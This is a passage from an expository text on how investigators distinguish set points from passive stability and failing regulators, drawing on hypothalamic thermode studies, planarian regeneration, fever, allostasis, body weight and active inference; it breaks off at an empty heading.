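Physiologists have given the body's temperature regulation a false reading by warming or cooling the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that contains temperature-sensitive nerve cells. *Temperature Regulation by Hypothalamic Proportional Control with an Adjustable Set Point* (Hammel, Jackson and colleagues, 1963) describes doing this in conscious animals, including dogs, with thermodes, implanted devices that heat or cool the tissue around them. Warming the hypothalamus makes a dog pant and lose heat even though the rest of its body is no warmer. Cooling it makes the dog shiver and produce heat. The body's temperature then moves in the opposite direction to the false reading, as it does in the room.

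If a dog had a loop gain of 9 and sensed temperature only in its hypothalamus, a thermode that kept this region 1 °C warmer than the rest of the body would lower body temperature by 0.9 °C. If the thermode instead held the region at 41 °C, the reading would no longer depend on body temperature. The loop would then be open, and the dog would keep shedding heat until its effectors reached their limit. In practice, the skin, spinal cord and abdomen also contain temperature sensors, which oppose the false signal as the body cools. An investigator who ignored them would underestimate the gain of the whole system.

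These experiments are strong evidence against passive stability. Warming a spot in the brain adds far too little heat to change the body's temperature directly, and any direct effect would be to warm the body rather than cool it. The response is also not a general reaction to disturbed tissue, since warming and cooling the spot have opposite effects.

But they don't show that the brain stores a target temperature as a separate quantity. Some physiologists think body temperature settles where several partly independent responses balance, as in the room with a heater set to 22 °C and a cooler set to 18 °C. Changing the reading of a sensor that all the responses shared would move that balance too.

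### Rewriting the target

If an investigator changes a stored value and the system then uses its existing machinery to reach the new value and hold it against disturbances, she has good reason to think that the value was a set point. She has to know whether she changed the stored value or the sensor, because she can't tell from the system's behaviour alone. In a thermostat, a sensor that reads 5 degrees too high has the same effect on the room as a set point lowered by 5 degrees.

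Levin (2023), in *Darwin's agential materials*, uses the Game of Life to explain why this matters for biology. In the game, squares on a grid switch on and off according to simple rules about their neighbours, and small patterns called gliders travel across the grid. Someone who wanted a glider to travel at a different angle would find it very hard to work out which rule to change. Changing a set point avoids the need to work out which underlying rule to change.

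But moving the wall a spring is attached to also changes where the block rests. The person moving the wall does the work of moving the block, whereas someone who turns up a thermostat does almost none of the work of heating the room. A convincing change of target should therefore take little work compared with its effect, last after the experimenter stops intervening, and leave the system resisting disturbances around the new value.

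The best-known attempt to do this in a whole animal uses planarian flatworms. A piece cut from the middle of a worm normally grows a head at the front and a tail at the back. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017) briefly interfered with the electrical signalling between cells in such pieces and obtained worms that went on growing two heads.

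The researchers cut up worms from a clonal strain of *Dugesia japonica* and, within half an hour, put the pieces in octanol, which blocks gap junctions, the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange electrical current and small molecules. They renewed the solution daily for three days and then moved the pieces to plain spring water. After 21 days, 25% of nearly 600 worms had a head at each end, 72% looked normal, and about 3% had no eyes. Octanol washes out of the worms' tissues within a day.

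When Durant and colleagues cut both heads off 100 two-headed worms and left them in plain water, all 100 grew two heads again. The team could repeat this for months, until the worms were too small to cut. The worms also remained two-headed when they reproduced by splitting.

The drug had also affected the worms that looked normal, though most experimenters would have assumed it hadn't. When these worms had their heads and tails cut off again in plain water, 23% of 155 grew two heads. The rest still looked normal, and after later cuts, about the same proportion of their descendants grew two heads. Another dose of octanol didn't change the odds, as 24.5% of 439 worms grew two heads. Two adjacent pieces of the same worm could turn out differently.

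Durant and colleagues then looked for a physical difference between untreated worms and these outwardly normal ones. Genes that mark head and tail tissue were active in the usual places, and dividing stem cells were distributed as usual. But a voltage-sensitive dye showed that the altered worms had a depolarised region near the tail as well as the usual one near the head. Cells in these regions have a smaller voltage across their membranes than cells elsewhere. The dye showed only about the outermost 50 micrometres of tissue. The comparison also concentrated on worms that later grew two heads, so it doesn't establish how often a worm with a depolarised tail later regenerates normally.

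If the voltage pattern matters, changing it should bring back the usual anatomy. Durant and colleagues cut 102 two-headed worms and treated them with SCH-28080, a drug that blocks an ion pump and increases the voltage across cell membranes. Of these, 34% grew a single head and continued to do so through at least four more rounds of cutting. All 102 worms that received only the solvent remained two-headed. The same drug reduced to 1% the proportion of the outwardly normal worms that grew two heads after the next cut.

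This is better evidence than the original doubling, because the experimenters chose the treatment based on a hypothesis about voltage, and the treatment changed how the worms regenerated in later rounds without the drug. However, according to *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration*, a review of this field, SCH-28080 can make ordinary pieces regenerate without a head. The drug may therefore suppress head formation in general, rather than restore a stored instruction to make one head.

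There is little reason to suspect mutations. The worms belonged to one clone, a quarter of them changed in the same way, and a brief drug treatment could reverse the change. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies*, a study of another flatworm, also reports that octanol doesn't alter genetic sequences. Lasting changes in which genes are active are still possible, and Durant and colleagues think they probably contribute.

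### Tadpoles and newts

Other experiments change the starting conditions without changing the supposed target. In *Normalized Shape and Location of Perturbed Craniofacial Structures in the Xenopus Tadpole*, Vandenberg, Adams and Levin (2012) produced frog tadpoles with misshapen faces. Over the first few months, the shapes and relative positions of the jaws and gill arches became largely normal. If each part moved a fixed distance in a fixed direction, parts that started in the wrong place would also finish in the wrong place.

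Gerhard Fankhauser's *Maintenance of Normal Structure in Heteroploid Salamander Larvae* (1945) describes newt larvae with extra sets of chromosomes, which make cells larger. Their kidney tubules were still about the usual width because fewer cells formed the wall. Where the cells were largest, a single cell could bend around to enclose the channel. So the larvae were not following a rule that fixed the number of cells in the wall.

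In both cases, the animal arrives at a similar result by a different route, which is plasticity in Sommerhoff and Nagel's sense. But passive stability can also produce this. Attraction between neighbouring tissues might draw a displaced jaw into place, and fluid pressure inside a tubule might set its width regardless of cell size. To rule this out, an experimenter would need to find the signal that represents the jaw's position or the tubule's width and falsify it.

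### A switch without a stored goal

The worms' regeneration also has a simpler explanation. Many developmental biologists think that each wound in a planarian becomes a head or a tail according to the chemical signals around it. Wnt signals promote a tail, and substances made at the front of the body, such as the protein Notum, block them. If head and tail signals suppress each other, each wound will settle into one of two states. *The role of early bioelectric signals in the regeneration* describes the two ends as distinct biochemical states established by mutual repression. It reports that depolarising injured tissue for just the first three hours after cutting leads to two heads.

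A ball in a tray with two hollows behaves in a similar way. A brief tilt moves it from one hollow to the other. It then returns to the new hollow after small knocks, until an opposite tilt sends it back. Nothing in the tray compares the ball's position with a stored value. So the lasting effect of a brief treatment doesn't prove that the treatment rewrote a target, even if another drug reverses the effect. Cells could hold such a state electrically. *Bioelectric memory*, a modelling study of frog and mammalian cells, describes how some combinations of ion channels make a cell's voltage stable at either of two levels.

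Nogi, Zhang and colleagues (2009), in *A Novel Biological Activity of Praziquantel Requiring Voltage-Operated Ca2+ Channel β Subunits*, explained two-headed worms without assuming a stored goal. Of 285 trunk pieces treated with praziquantel, a drug for parasitic flatworm infections, 87% grew two heads, compared with none of more than 1,000 pieces after surgery alone. The drug lets more calcium into cells. In their model, which they call speculative, calcium normally varies along the body and lowers β-catenin, a protein that carries the Wnt signal inside cells. A wound makes a tail only where β-catenin exceeds a threshold. Extra calcium evens out the variation and lowers β-catenin everywhere, so both ends make heads.

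Blocking calcium entry also produced two heads, in about 10% of pieces. Nogi and colleagues attribute this to a flattened gradient that makes tail formation less reliable. Opposite treatments could both push a system into one of its few stable states, but it would be odd for them to write the same new instruction. The paper doesn't report cutting the two-headed worms again in plain water, so the flattened-gradient model still has to explain why the two-headed form persists.

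Durant and colleagues call the voltage pattern a switch as well as a memory. Their model of the outwardly normal worms also fits poorly with the idea that octanol writes a new target. In the model, a signal running from head to tail keeps regeneration normal, and octanol breaks it down, leaving the outcome to chance. The 25% of pieces that grow two heads would then come from worms that had lost a target rather than acquired a two-headed one. *Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria* (Pietak, Bischof and colleagues, 2019), a study from Levin's laboratory, likewise predicted the proportions of abnormal worms from self-assembling chemical gradients.

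A switch can store a set point, as it does in a thermostat with two settings, and the worms might use their switch in the same way. The switch and set-point accounts differ in whether anything compares the present anatomy with the stored pattern and acts on the difference.

The uncut worms give some evidence that nothing continuously compares the body with the stored target. When someone turns up a working thermostat in a cold room, the heating responds without any further disturbance. But a worm that will grow two heads when it is next cut can live with one head for weeks. Levin could reply that injury starts the comparison, which is plausible for an animal whose main repairs follow injury.

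Hill and Petersen (2018), in *Positional information specifies the site of organ regeneration and not tissue maintenance*, found a similar mismatch in planarian eyes. When they silenced the gene for Notum, the worms grew a new pair of eyes in front of the old pair. All 40 eyes removed from the new pair grew back, but only 1 of the 38 removed from the old pair did. Yet in worms left alone, both pairs lasted all 200 days of the experiment, although planarians replace their eye cells in about 60 days.

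If the worms had been comparing the number or position of their eyes with a stored pattern, we would expect a pair to disappear. Hill and Petersen suggest instead that each existing eye captures passing precursor cells, which maintain it even in the wrong place. But misplaced eyes don't always last. In *Nuclear receptor NR4A is required for patterning*, silencing a different gene made worms grow new eyes further and further back while the old ones faded. The pattern had still not settled after as long as 21 weeks.

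Experimenters could decide between the accounts by trying many different targets. If the worm has a set point, an experimenter who understood how it stored its anatomy should be able to specify a head a fifth larger than usual, and the worm should restore that size after different injuries. If the worm has a switch with a few stable states, it would return to one of those instead. *Long-range neural and gap junction protein-mediated cues control polarity during planarian regeneration* (2010) reports that worms grew new heads at their sides as well as at the back, and that these body axes returned in later rounds of regeneration. This shows that worms can store more than a choice between one head and two, but it doesn't rule out switches, because each wound could have its own.

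A more direct test would be to look for the error signal. If regeneration works as Levin proposes, some signal should depend on the difference between the current body and the stored target, and should disappear when the two match, however the worm reached that shape. Holding this signal at zero should stop regeneration before the head is complete, and keeping it high should make growth continue past the head's proper size. If the worms have only a switch, experimenters could still change which structure grows at a wound, but they would find no signal that depends on how much of it is missing.

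## Telling a moved set point from a failing regulator

The heated room has a set point of 20 °C and a loop gain of 9. When d, its temperature with the heater off, is 0 °C, the room settles at 18 °C. Suppose one morning, in the same weather, it settles at 16 °C instead. Someone may have turned the thermostat down, or the heating may be failing. The table shows the room's temperature in other weather under each explanation.

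| State of the heating | d = −10 | d = 0 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Set point lowered to 17.8 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
| Gain reduced from 9 to 4 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| Heater can supply at most 16 degrees of warming | 6 | 16 | 19 |
| Heater stuck at 16 degrees of warming | 6 | 16 | 26 |

In all four abnormal cases, the room is at 16 °C and the heater is supplying 16 degrees of warming, so that morning's readings can't distinguish them, but a change in the weather can. If the set point has moved, the room's temperature stays as steady as before when the weather changes, but around a lower value. If the heating is failing, the temperature shifts more than before, at least when the weather changes in one direction. A partial loss of gain is the hardest fault to spot, because here it differs from a lowered set point by only one degree. The investigator also has to check the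 sensor, since a false reading can look just like a lowered set point.

### Fever, heat stroke and torpor

A patient with a temperature of 40.5 °C may have a fever or heat stroke. While a fever is rising, the patient feels cold, shivers and reaches for blankets, and the blood vessels in the skin narrow. These responses warm a body that is already hotter than usual, which makes sense if the infection has raised the set point. Infection does this largely through prostaglandin E2, which acts on the hypothalamus.

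In heat stroke, the body takes in or produces heat faster than it can lose it. At least at first, the skin vessels widen and the patient sweats to bring the temperature down. These effectors may be overwhelmed, like the heater that can supply only 16 degrees of warming, or they may be failing. Some patients have stopped sweating, but their dry skin doesn't mean that the set point has risen.

An observer who sees the patient only once can misread the effectors. When a fever levels off, the body has reached its new set point and the shivering stops. When the fever breaks, the set point falls while the body is still hot, so the patient flushes and sweats much as in heat stroke. Unlike in heat stroke, the temperature then comes down. The response to paracetamol or ibuprofen is another test. These drugs lower a fever by reducing prostaglandin production, but they don't help in heat stroke, which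 doctors treat by cooling the body directly.

Checking several effectors also helps, because a fault often affects only one, whereas a moved set point should redirect all the effectors that use it. In the 1970s, Matthew Kluger and colleagues found that desert iguanas injected with bacteria ran a fever by choosing warmer places, although lizards produce little heat of their own.

In torpor, the set point falls. Many small mammals and birds save energy by letting their body temperature drop by tens of degrees, and hibernators do this for days or weeks at a time. A torpid animal can be as cold and motionless as one whose heating has failed, but if the air gets cold enough, many torpid animals start producing heat again and hold their temperature at a new, much lower level. As an animal enters hibernation, cooling its hypothalamus can also trigger heat production, and the temperature at which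 this happens falls as hibernation deepens. *Beyond canonical homeostasis* (Burggren and Wang, 2026) describes hibernators that keep their bodies slightly above freezing, and cites evidence that these animals actively suppress their metabolism. It also mentions irregular temperature fluctuations in some hibernating species, which a steady low set point wouldn't explain.

### Allostasis and its critics

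Some researchers think bodies normally regulate themselves through changes of this kind. Sterling and Eyer (1988), in *Allostasis*, introduced the term "allostasis" and defined it as achieving stability through change. Ramsay and Woods (2014), in *Clarifying the Roles of Homeostasis and Allostasis in Physiological Regulation*, divide the original theory into three claims. The first is that regulation is most efficient when it anticipates needs from past experience. The second is that the level at which the body defends a variable can and should change with circumstances. The third is that the brain coordinates the many responses involved, sometimes at the expense of one variable, to reach the best overall compromise.

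Peter Sterling later put more weight on prediction. His paper *Allostasis* (2012) argues that regulation continually adjusts the body's internal state to promote survival and reproduction, rather than keeping it constant. It accepts that feedback is everywhere in the body, but holds that correcting errors after they occur is too inefficient to be the main mechanism. For example, a runner's muscles would always be short of oxygen if the heart sped up only after a shortage began.

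Defenders of homeostasis reply that Sterling is attacking a position its founders never held. According to Ramsay and Woods, the nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard used *fixité* to mean the stability of the internal environment, but later readers took it to mean constancy. Walter Cannon, who coined "homeostasis" in the 1920s, chose a prefix that means "similar" rather than "same", and allowed variables to move within a range. Biologists later borrowed the fixed set point from engineering. Roger Carpenter (2004) therefore thought allostasis was a vague cluster of ideas that had always belonged to homeostasis. He blamed the confusion on teachers who presented negative feedback as the only kind of biological control.

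This reply is right about the history of set points but less convincing about anticipation. Cannon knew that the sight of food could start digestive secretions, but he never discussed animals learning to prevent a disturbance. *A Copernican Approach to Brain Advancement* notes that Sterling's critics have mostly attacked his claims about constancy, and that few people deny that the brain anticipates. Some physiologists speak of "reactive" and "predictive" homeostasis.

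The meaning of "allostasis" has also changed. Sterling and Eyer used it for efficient regulation, but in 1993 McEwen and Stellar introduced "allostatic load" for the harm caused by holding a variable away from its previous level for a long time, and many researchers now associate allostasis with disease. Because a working regulator may also cause this harm, we can't tell from a high allostatic load whether a set point has moved or a regulator is failing.

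An investigator also needs to separate two ideas that the theory combines, a moved set point and an early response. Suppose a controller adds an anticipatory push, f, to its usual correction:

o = G × (r − q) + f

One can rewrite this as:

o = G × [(r + f/G) − q]

In a simple loop, an anticipatory push has the same effect as raising the set point by f/G. If the heater in the room supplies nine extra degrees of warming before a cold night, it behaves as though its set point had gone up by one degree. A second effector could distinguish the two. If an air conditioner shared the thermostat, a raised set point would also raise the temperature at which the air conditioner turns on, but a push sent only to the heater would not.

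Ramsay and Woods give a real case in which researchers disagree about these readings. Blood glucose drops shortly before a meal. Some researchers treat the drop as an error that makes the animal eat. Others point out that animals expecting food release insulin in advance, which lowers glucose and limits its rise after the meal. If the drop is an error that causes eating, preventing it should delay the meal. If it is preparation, it should occur when the animal expects food, even if none arrives.

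### Blood pressure over a day

Sterling and Eyer used blood pressure as an example of allostasis. Blood pressure usually falls during sleep, rises around waking, and climbs with exercise, pain or an argument. The standard way of recording it misses most of this variation. Atlas of Science's *the enigma of blood pressure variation* describes a portable monitor that takes a reading every 15 minutes by day and every 30 minutes at night, which gives about 76 readings in the time the heart beats at least 100,000 times.

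Sterling argues in *Predictive regulation and human design* that the brain predicts what blood pressure the body will need and uses several mechanisms to produce it. Nerves act within seconds, hormones take longer, and an appetite for salt takes longer still. But weak regulation would also make pressure vary, so the daily record can't support this account by itself.

Exercise provides a better test. When a person is at rest, a rise in blood pressure stretches sensors in the arteries, and a reflex slows the heart. Sennesh, Theriault and colleagues (2022), in *Interoception as modeling, allostasis as control*, point out that during exercise both pressure and heart rate must rise, so the brain has to modify the reflex. It could switch the reflex off or move its set point. To tell which, physiologists have placed a sealed collar around a volunteer's neck and applied suction, which stretches the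 carotid arteries as high pressure would. During exercise, the suction still lowers heart rate and blood pressure. The reflex corrects about as strongly as it does at rest, but around a higher pressure, as expected if its set point had risen.

The same idea is more controversial as an explanation of chronic high blood pressure. *Self-Organization of Blood Pressure Regulation* argues that homeostasis needs a reference value "cast in stone" and yet must constantly retune it, and proposes a self-organised system with no set point instead. These two requirements don't contradict each other, because a set point doesn't have to be fixed. But the argument raises a real difficulty, because a set point that can always move could explain any blood pressure.

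### A set point that fits any record

The equation for the heater, o = G × (r − q), can be solved for the set point:

r = q + o/G

If the set point r may change at every moment, this formula can fit any record of q and o, even one from a broken regulator. If the heater is stuck at 18 degrees of warming, the room is at 8, 18 and 28 °C for d of −10, 0 and 10. With a gain of 9, the formula gives set points of 10, 20 and 30 °C. With a gain of 1, it gives 26, 36 and 46 °C, which fit just as well. A day of hourly readings gives 24 equations in 25 unknowns, which are the gain and a set point for each hour. An observer with the same freedom could explain any drift in a language model's behaviour during a long run as a change of goal.

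The stuck heater's supposed set point rises by exactly as much as the weather warms the room, which suggests that something is wrong. A set point that always follows the disturbance has no effect, because the system never resists anything.

Burggren and Wang describe how the concentration of a blue crab's blood follows that of the water as salinity falls from 35 to 27 parts per thousand. Below 27, the crab keeps its blood more concentrated than the water, though the blood's concentration still falls slowly. It is simpler to say that the crab doesn't regulate this concentration in saltier water, perhaps because doing so would waste energy, than to say that its set point matches the water's concentration until salinity falls to 27. In the saltier water, its regulation is neither failing nor following a moved set point.

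An investigator can make a moving set point testable by assuming that the set point r and the gain G stay constant for a while, estimating them, and predicting later room temperatures. Suppose she has readings from the room at d = −10 and d = 0 in the cases from the first table. If the room was at 15 and then 16 °C, the heater supplied 25 and then 16 degrees of warming. The output fell by nine when the room warmed by one, so G is 9 and r is 17.8 °C. She should then expect 17 °C when d reaches 10. If the room was at 14 and then 16 °C, the same calculation gives a gain of 4, a set point of 20 °C and a prediction of 18 °C. If the output stayed at 16 throughout, the estimated gain is zero, and she can't tell whether the heater is stuck or had reached its limit until the weather gets milder.

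The period has to be longer than the loop's response time and shorter than the time the set point takes to move. The observer should choose it before looking at the results, or she could keep cutting the record into shorter pieces until every piece fitted. This approach won't work if the set point changes as quickly as the disturbances do.

She can also tie the set point to a cue, c, that she measures separately:

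r = r₀ + k × c

The 24 hourly readings now have to determine only three unknowns: r₀, k and the gain. The cue might be the time of day, the length of daylight or the concentration of a hormone. Ideally, she can change the cue herself and see the effectors respond before the regulated variable moves.

Ground squirrels provide convincing evidence of a moving set point. They fatten before winter and become lean again by spring, even in a laboratory with plenty of food. The physiologist Nicholas Mrosovsky and colleagues temporarily withheld food from squirrels that were already losing weight. When feeding resumed, the squirrels regained only enough to reach the weight expected for that point in the cycle, which was lower than their weight before the fast. Mrosovsky later used the word "rheostasis" for regulation that works at every moment while the regulated level changes over time.

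Less orderly cases still have no agreed test. During long voluntary breath-holds, for example, carbon dioxide in the blood of captive dolphins rises from 54 to 84 millimetres of mercury. Burggren and Wang regard such swings as normal for animals that breathe intermittently, but admit that nobody has identified criteria for distinguishing useful interruptions from failures of control. They suggest measuring how the gain changes with time and conditions, and looking for distinct "on" and "off" phases. This is sensible, but a paused regulator and a broken one would both show a gain of zero, so the investigator would have to wait to see whether regulation returned when the animal needed it.

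### Body weight

Many adults stay within a few kilograms of the same weight for years, and most people who lose weight by dieting regain it. A mechanism simpler than a set point can produce both patterns, although they are often taken as evidence of one. Larger bodies use more energy, so weight can settle where intake and use balance, without anything sensing it or comparing it with a target. If a person eats 2,400 kilocalories a day and uses 30 for each kilogram of body weight, intake and use balance at 80 kilograms. If an illness brings her down to 75 kilograms, she uses only 2,250 and slowly regains the weight. If she starts eating 2,550 a day, she settles at 85 kilograms.

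Sennesh and colleagues call such a level a settling point. It is a form of passive stability, so researchers can rule it out by finding responses that depend on sensed weight or fat.

There is good evidence of such responses. In 1995, Rudolph Leibel and colleagues reported that people kept about 10% below their usual weight used less energy than expected from the change in their bodies, while people kept 10% above it used more. Fat cells also release leptin, a hormone that signals to the brain how much fat the body has stored. Mice that can't make leptin eat too much and become obese. Leptin injections reverse both effects, in effect by correcting a false sensor reading.

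If each person had one strongly defended weight, it would be hard to explain why average weight has risen in so many countries within a few decades. A supporter of the set point theory could say that rich food has raised the set point. To avoid just adjusting the set point to fit the observed weights, she would have to name the feature of the diet responsible and predict what weight people would defend after eating it. The body also defends against weight loss and weight gain unequally. Low leptin makes people very hungry, but extra leptin does little for most people with obesity.

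Many researchers therefore prefer a range to a single value. The body acts strongly to raise weight below a lower limit and perhaps weakly to reduce it above an upper one. Between these limits, weight settles according to food and activity. Sennesh and colleagues use the term "settling range" for values among which a variable can move without provoking a response. A range fits the human evidence better than a pure settling point or a single set point, but it is harder to refute because it has two limits and both can move.

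### Temperature without a single stored value

If a system's effectors share a set point, moving it should redirect all of them. In 2007 the physiologist Andrej Romanovsky argued that the effectors that control body temperature don't share one. On his account, shivering, sweating, the narrowing of skin vessels and the search for warmth each have their own nerve pathway and threshold. They seem coordinated because they all respond to body temperature and all affect it. Normal body temperature is then the balance they reach, rather than a stored value.

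Satinoff and Rutstein reported in 1970 that rats with damage near the front of the hypothalamus could no longer keep warm in the cold by physiological means, but would still press a bar to turn on a heat lamp. If the damage had lowered a single set point, the rats should have stopped seeking warmth as well. The damage might instead have spared the set point and disabled only some effectors, so this result doesn't settle the question.

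General anaesthesia slightly raises the temperature at which patients start to sweat and greatly lowers the temperature at which they start to shiver. Shifting a single shared set point could not move the two thresholds in opposite directions. A single set point could still fit both thresholds if the anaesthetic widened the range of errors that trigger no response, but an investigator could then learn little from the set point about when either response begins.

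In practice, an investigator should measure the threshold of each effector separately under either account. If infection raises the thresholds for shivering and sweating together, it is reasonable to say that the set point has risen, whether or not any cell stores it. If the thresholds move apart, as they do under anaesthesia, it is better to say that the body is regulating its temperature less tightly.

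### A formal model of allostasis

Khan (2025), in *[Social] Allostasis*, presents a simulation in which the rule for moving the set point is explicit. Six simulated animals search for food and company. Each has an energy level between 0 and 1 and a set point for energy that starts at 0.7. A stress signal, C, loosely based on the hormone cortisol, rises when the animal's needs exceed what it can see around it:

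change in C = 0.005 × (average error − average available resources)

In animals with allostasis, the stress signal moves the set point, I:

change in I = −2 × (change in C) + 0.001 × (0.7 − I)

If C rises quickly by 0.05, the set point drops from 0.7 to about 0.6. If C then stays level, the set point drifts back to about 0.66 after 1,000 steps. An animal in a poor environment therefore looks for less food for a while.

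Khan ran the simulation in worlds with steady food, gradual seasons and abrupt shortages, and reports that animals with allostasis stayed viable (kept their energy above zero) for longer than animals with fixed set points. Khan also measured how far the animals' internal variables were from their set points, but this measure automatically favours allostasis. An animal whose energy has fallen to 0.6 can reduce that distance to zero by lowering its set point to 0.6, without eating.

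The stress signal is the kind of cue a test needs, since an investigator could measure it and use it to predict the set point. But the signal depends partly on the error, which depends on the set point, so it isn't a fully independent cue. The model also includes less prediction than Sterling's theory requires, because the stress signal responds to the food an animal can see and the needs it already has, not to a forecast of scarcity.

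### Set points as expected sensations

Active inference, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, holds that the brain predicts its own sensations and can reduce a mismatch by changing the prediction or by acting to make it come true. When it acts, the predicted sensation serves as the set point. On this theory, a cold person shivers because her brain predicts that she will feel warm, and she keeps shivering until she does.

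Stephan, Manjaly and colleagues (2016), in *Allostatic Self-efficacy*, work this out for a simple bodily reflex. The reflex holds a belief about the value a bodily variable should have, in the form of a bell-shaped probability distribution. The mean of the distribution, μ, is the set point. Its precision, π, is one divided by the variance, so it is high when the body can tolerate only a narrow range, as with oxygen in the blood. If the sensor reports the variable as y, without distortion, the corrective action is:

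a = π × (μ − y)

This is the heater's equation with precision in place of gain. The action sets how fast the variable changes, so the loop keeps correcting until no error remains. Allostasis then means changing μ or π in advance.

In their simulation, the set point starts at 1 and a disturbance pushes the variable away by 1.5. The reflex brings it back. A higher level then predicts more disturbances in the same direction and raises the set point to 2, so the next one leaves the variable further from the danger threshold. Later, the higher level predicts a disturbance but not its direction. Moving the set point might make things worse, so the higher level raises the precision from 1 to 4 instead. The variable then recovers much faster, but the reflex also reacts more strongly to sensor noise.

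The simulation shows how a reflex could follow a moving set point, but Stephan and colleagues don't model the level that makes the predictions. Rearranging their equation gives μ = y + a/π, the same formula as for the free set point. The precision can also change over time, which adds even more ways to fit a record after the event. The theory becomes testable when an investigator says what the brain has learned to expect and derives μ and π from that.

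In this theory, it also matters how the brain reduces the mismatch between expectation and sensation. If the expectation changed to match the sensation, the error would vanish and the body would do nothing about the cold. In the reflex that Stephan and colleagues describe, incoming signals cannot change the expectation, so only action can reduce the error. They consider regulation to be failing when sensations remain far from a precise expectation. They suggest that the brain monitors such failures, and that fatigue may be its first response, followed by depression if it concludes that it has lost control. This hypothesis about patients still needs testing.

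In *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020) say that even a single-celled organism "expects" to be in the states that keep it alive, so the term doesn't imply conscious thought. They caution that a system may behave as if it were minimising the mismatch between its expected and actual states without calculating it. A good fit to the equations is therefore weak evidence that the system stores an expectation.

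### Looking for a higher goal

A set point may move because a higher loop, as in Powers's hierarchy, is using it to regulate something else. In an example from Stephan and colleagues, an animal facing a possible fight raises its set points for blood pressure and stress hormones to protect the body as a whole. Someone observing only the blood pressure would see a changing goal, even though the higher goal stayed the same.

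The disturbance test can be repeated at this level. With Q for the suspected higher variable, R for its set point and K for the higher loop's gain, the lower set point would be:

r = r₀ + K × (R − Q)

The investigator pushes on Q and checks whether r moves in the direction that opposes the push. For blood pressure during exercise, Q might be how well the blood supplies the muscles. Alam and Smirk did something close to this in the 1930s by inflating a cuff around a limb that had just been exercising. The cuff trapped blood and waste products in the muscle, and the person's blood pressure stayed high until they released it. This suggests that the state of the muscles helps determine the pressure the body maintains.

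Killing bacteria is easily mistaken for the higher goal of fever. Injections of dead bacteria also cause fever, because the body responds to substances that bacteria contain, and it may go on responding when there are no live bacteria left to kill. Kluger and colleagues found that infected lizards survived better at fever temperatures. Survival explains why fever evolved, which is its function, but doesn't by itself identify a variable that the body senses and corrects.

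Sometimes there may be no higher goal to find. The ground squirrel's weight follows an internal yearly rhythm that fattens it for winter, and this rhythm continues even in a laboratory with constant light and temperature. If disturbing the squirrel's food supply, warmth or fat stores doesn't change the schedule, the investigator has reason to think that a clock moves the set point, rather than a higher loop correcting an error.

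## Choosing variables and boundaries in alien, engineered and hybrid systems

The tests described so far all start from a suspected variable, and knowledge of a system's relatives can often suggest one. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) points out that someone who meets an unfamiliar fish can expect fish-like behaviour. A hybrot, which is part robot and part living brain tissue, has no familiar relatives to guide such expectations. An alien organism would have relatives and a normal environment, but the investigator might know nothing about either.

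She therefore has to decide which variables to measure, where the system ends, how long to watch it and what kind of space it acts in.

### What to measure, and where the system ends

The variable that matters may not belong to any single part. Levin (2019), in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, gives an example from early embryos. Cells on each side of the midline normally switch on the genes for that side, which helps to place the heart and other organs. If experimenters interfere with certain earlier signals, each region takes on a left or right identity at random, but all the cells in a region take the same one. Someone who recorded one cell from each of many embryos would see only randomness, because the regularity is in the agreement between neighbours. (This agreement is only a candidate for regulation, since cells that copy their neighbours would also agree without comparing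 anything with a target.)

The boundary of the system affects what counts as a disturbance. Suppose someone who lives in the heated room opens the window whenever it gets stuffy. The open window is a disturbance if the system is just the thermostat and heater, but opening it is a correction if the system includes the occupant. Levin defines an individual as the set of parts that work towards particular goal states. This is hard to apply to an unfamiliar system, because finding the boundary and finding the goal each require knowing the other. The investigator can start with a provisional boundary and prevent each part in turn from responding. If this weakens a correction, the part probably belongs to the control loop.

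An investigator can also watch for too short a time or in the wrong space. If a surgeon grafts a salamander's tail onto its flank, the tail slowly turns into a limb. An observer who watched for an hour, or only recorded where the salamander went, would miss this. Levin describes such changes as movement through anatomical space, where each point is a possible body shape. Cells can also move through a chemical space by changing which genes are active, without changing location.

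### A screening procedure

When there is no obvious candidate, the investigator can screen for one:

1. Record as many quantities as possible, in several places and over several time scales.
2. Look for quantities, or combinations of them, that vary less than their causes predict.
3. Disturb each of these and look for an action that opposes the push.
4. Repeat the test on new recordings and in new surroundings.

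The second step requires estimating how much a quantity would vary if nothing regulated it. For a combination of variables, the investigator can calculate this from the parts. If two variables are unrelated and each has a variance of 4, the difference between them should have a variance of 8. If its actual variance is 0.4, the stability factor is 1 − √20, or about −3.5, which is low enough to justify further investigation.

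This method can wrongly identify many quantities as regulated. Ten variables have 45 pairs, so testing each variable and one combination of each pair gives her 55 candidates. A test that wrongly passes 5% of unregulated quantities will pass about three of them by chance. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 94%. If she is also unsure of the system's edges and time scales, and tests three possible edges and four time scales, the 55 candidates become 660, and about 33 pass by chance.

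Testing the candidates that passed again on new recordings removes most of the three that passed by chance, since each should have only about a one in twenty chance of passing a second time. She could also use a stricter threshold from the start, such as 5% divided by 55, but she would then be more likely to miss weak regulation.

An investigator can't use new recordings to tell a regulated quantity from one that physics keeps constant. If a protein in a sealed dish switches back and forth between two forms, the amount of each form may vary widely while the total stays the same. The total would look tightly regulated in every recording. The third step shows that it isn't, because if the investigator adds more of the protein, the total rises by that amount and stays there. A system that regulated the total would remove the excess or make less.

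The same thing can happen in software. Shreesha and Levin (2024), in *Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences*, simulated an embryo as a grid of cells of two types that could change places but not type, so the number of cells of each type never varied. An automated screen for stable variables would rank these counts above everything the simulated embryo was working to achieve.

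Laboratory equipment is another source of false positives. The temperature of a cell culture hardly varies because the incubator has a thermostat. The regulation is real, but the control loop is outside the culture, as moving the dish to the bench would show. Moving a system can also reveal goals that weren't visible in its old surroundings, because a system has no need to correct a variable that nothing disturbs.

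### Sorting algorithms

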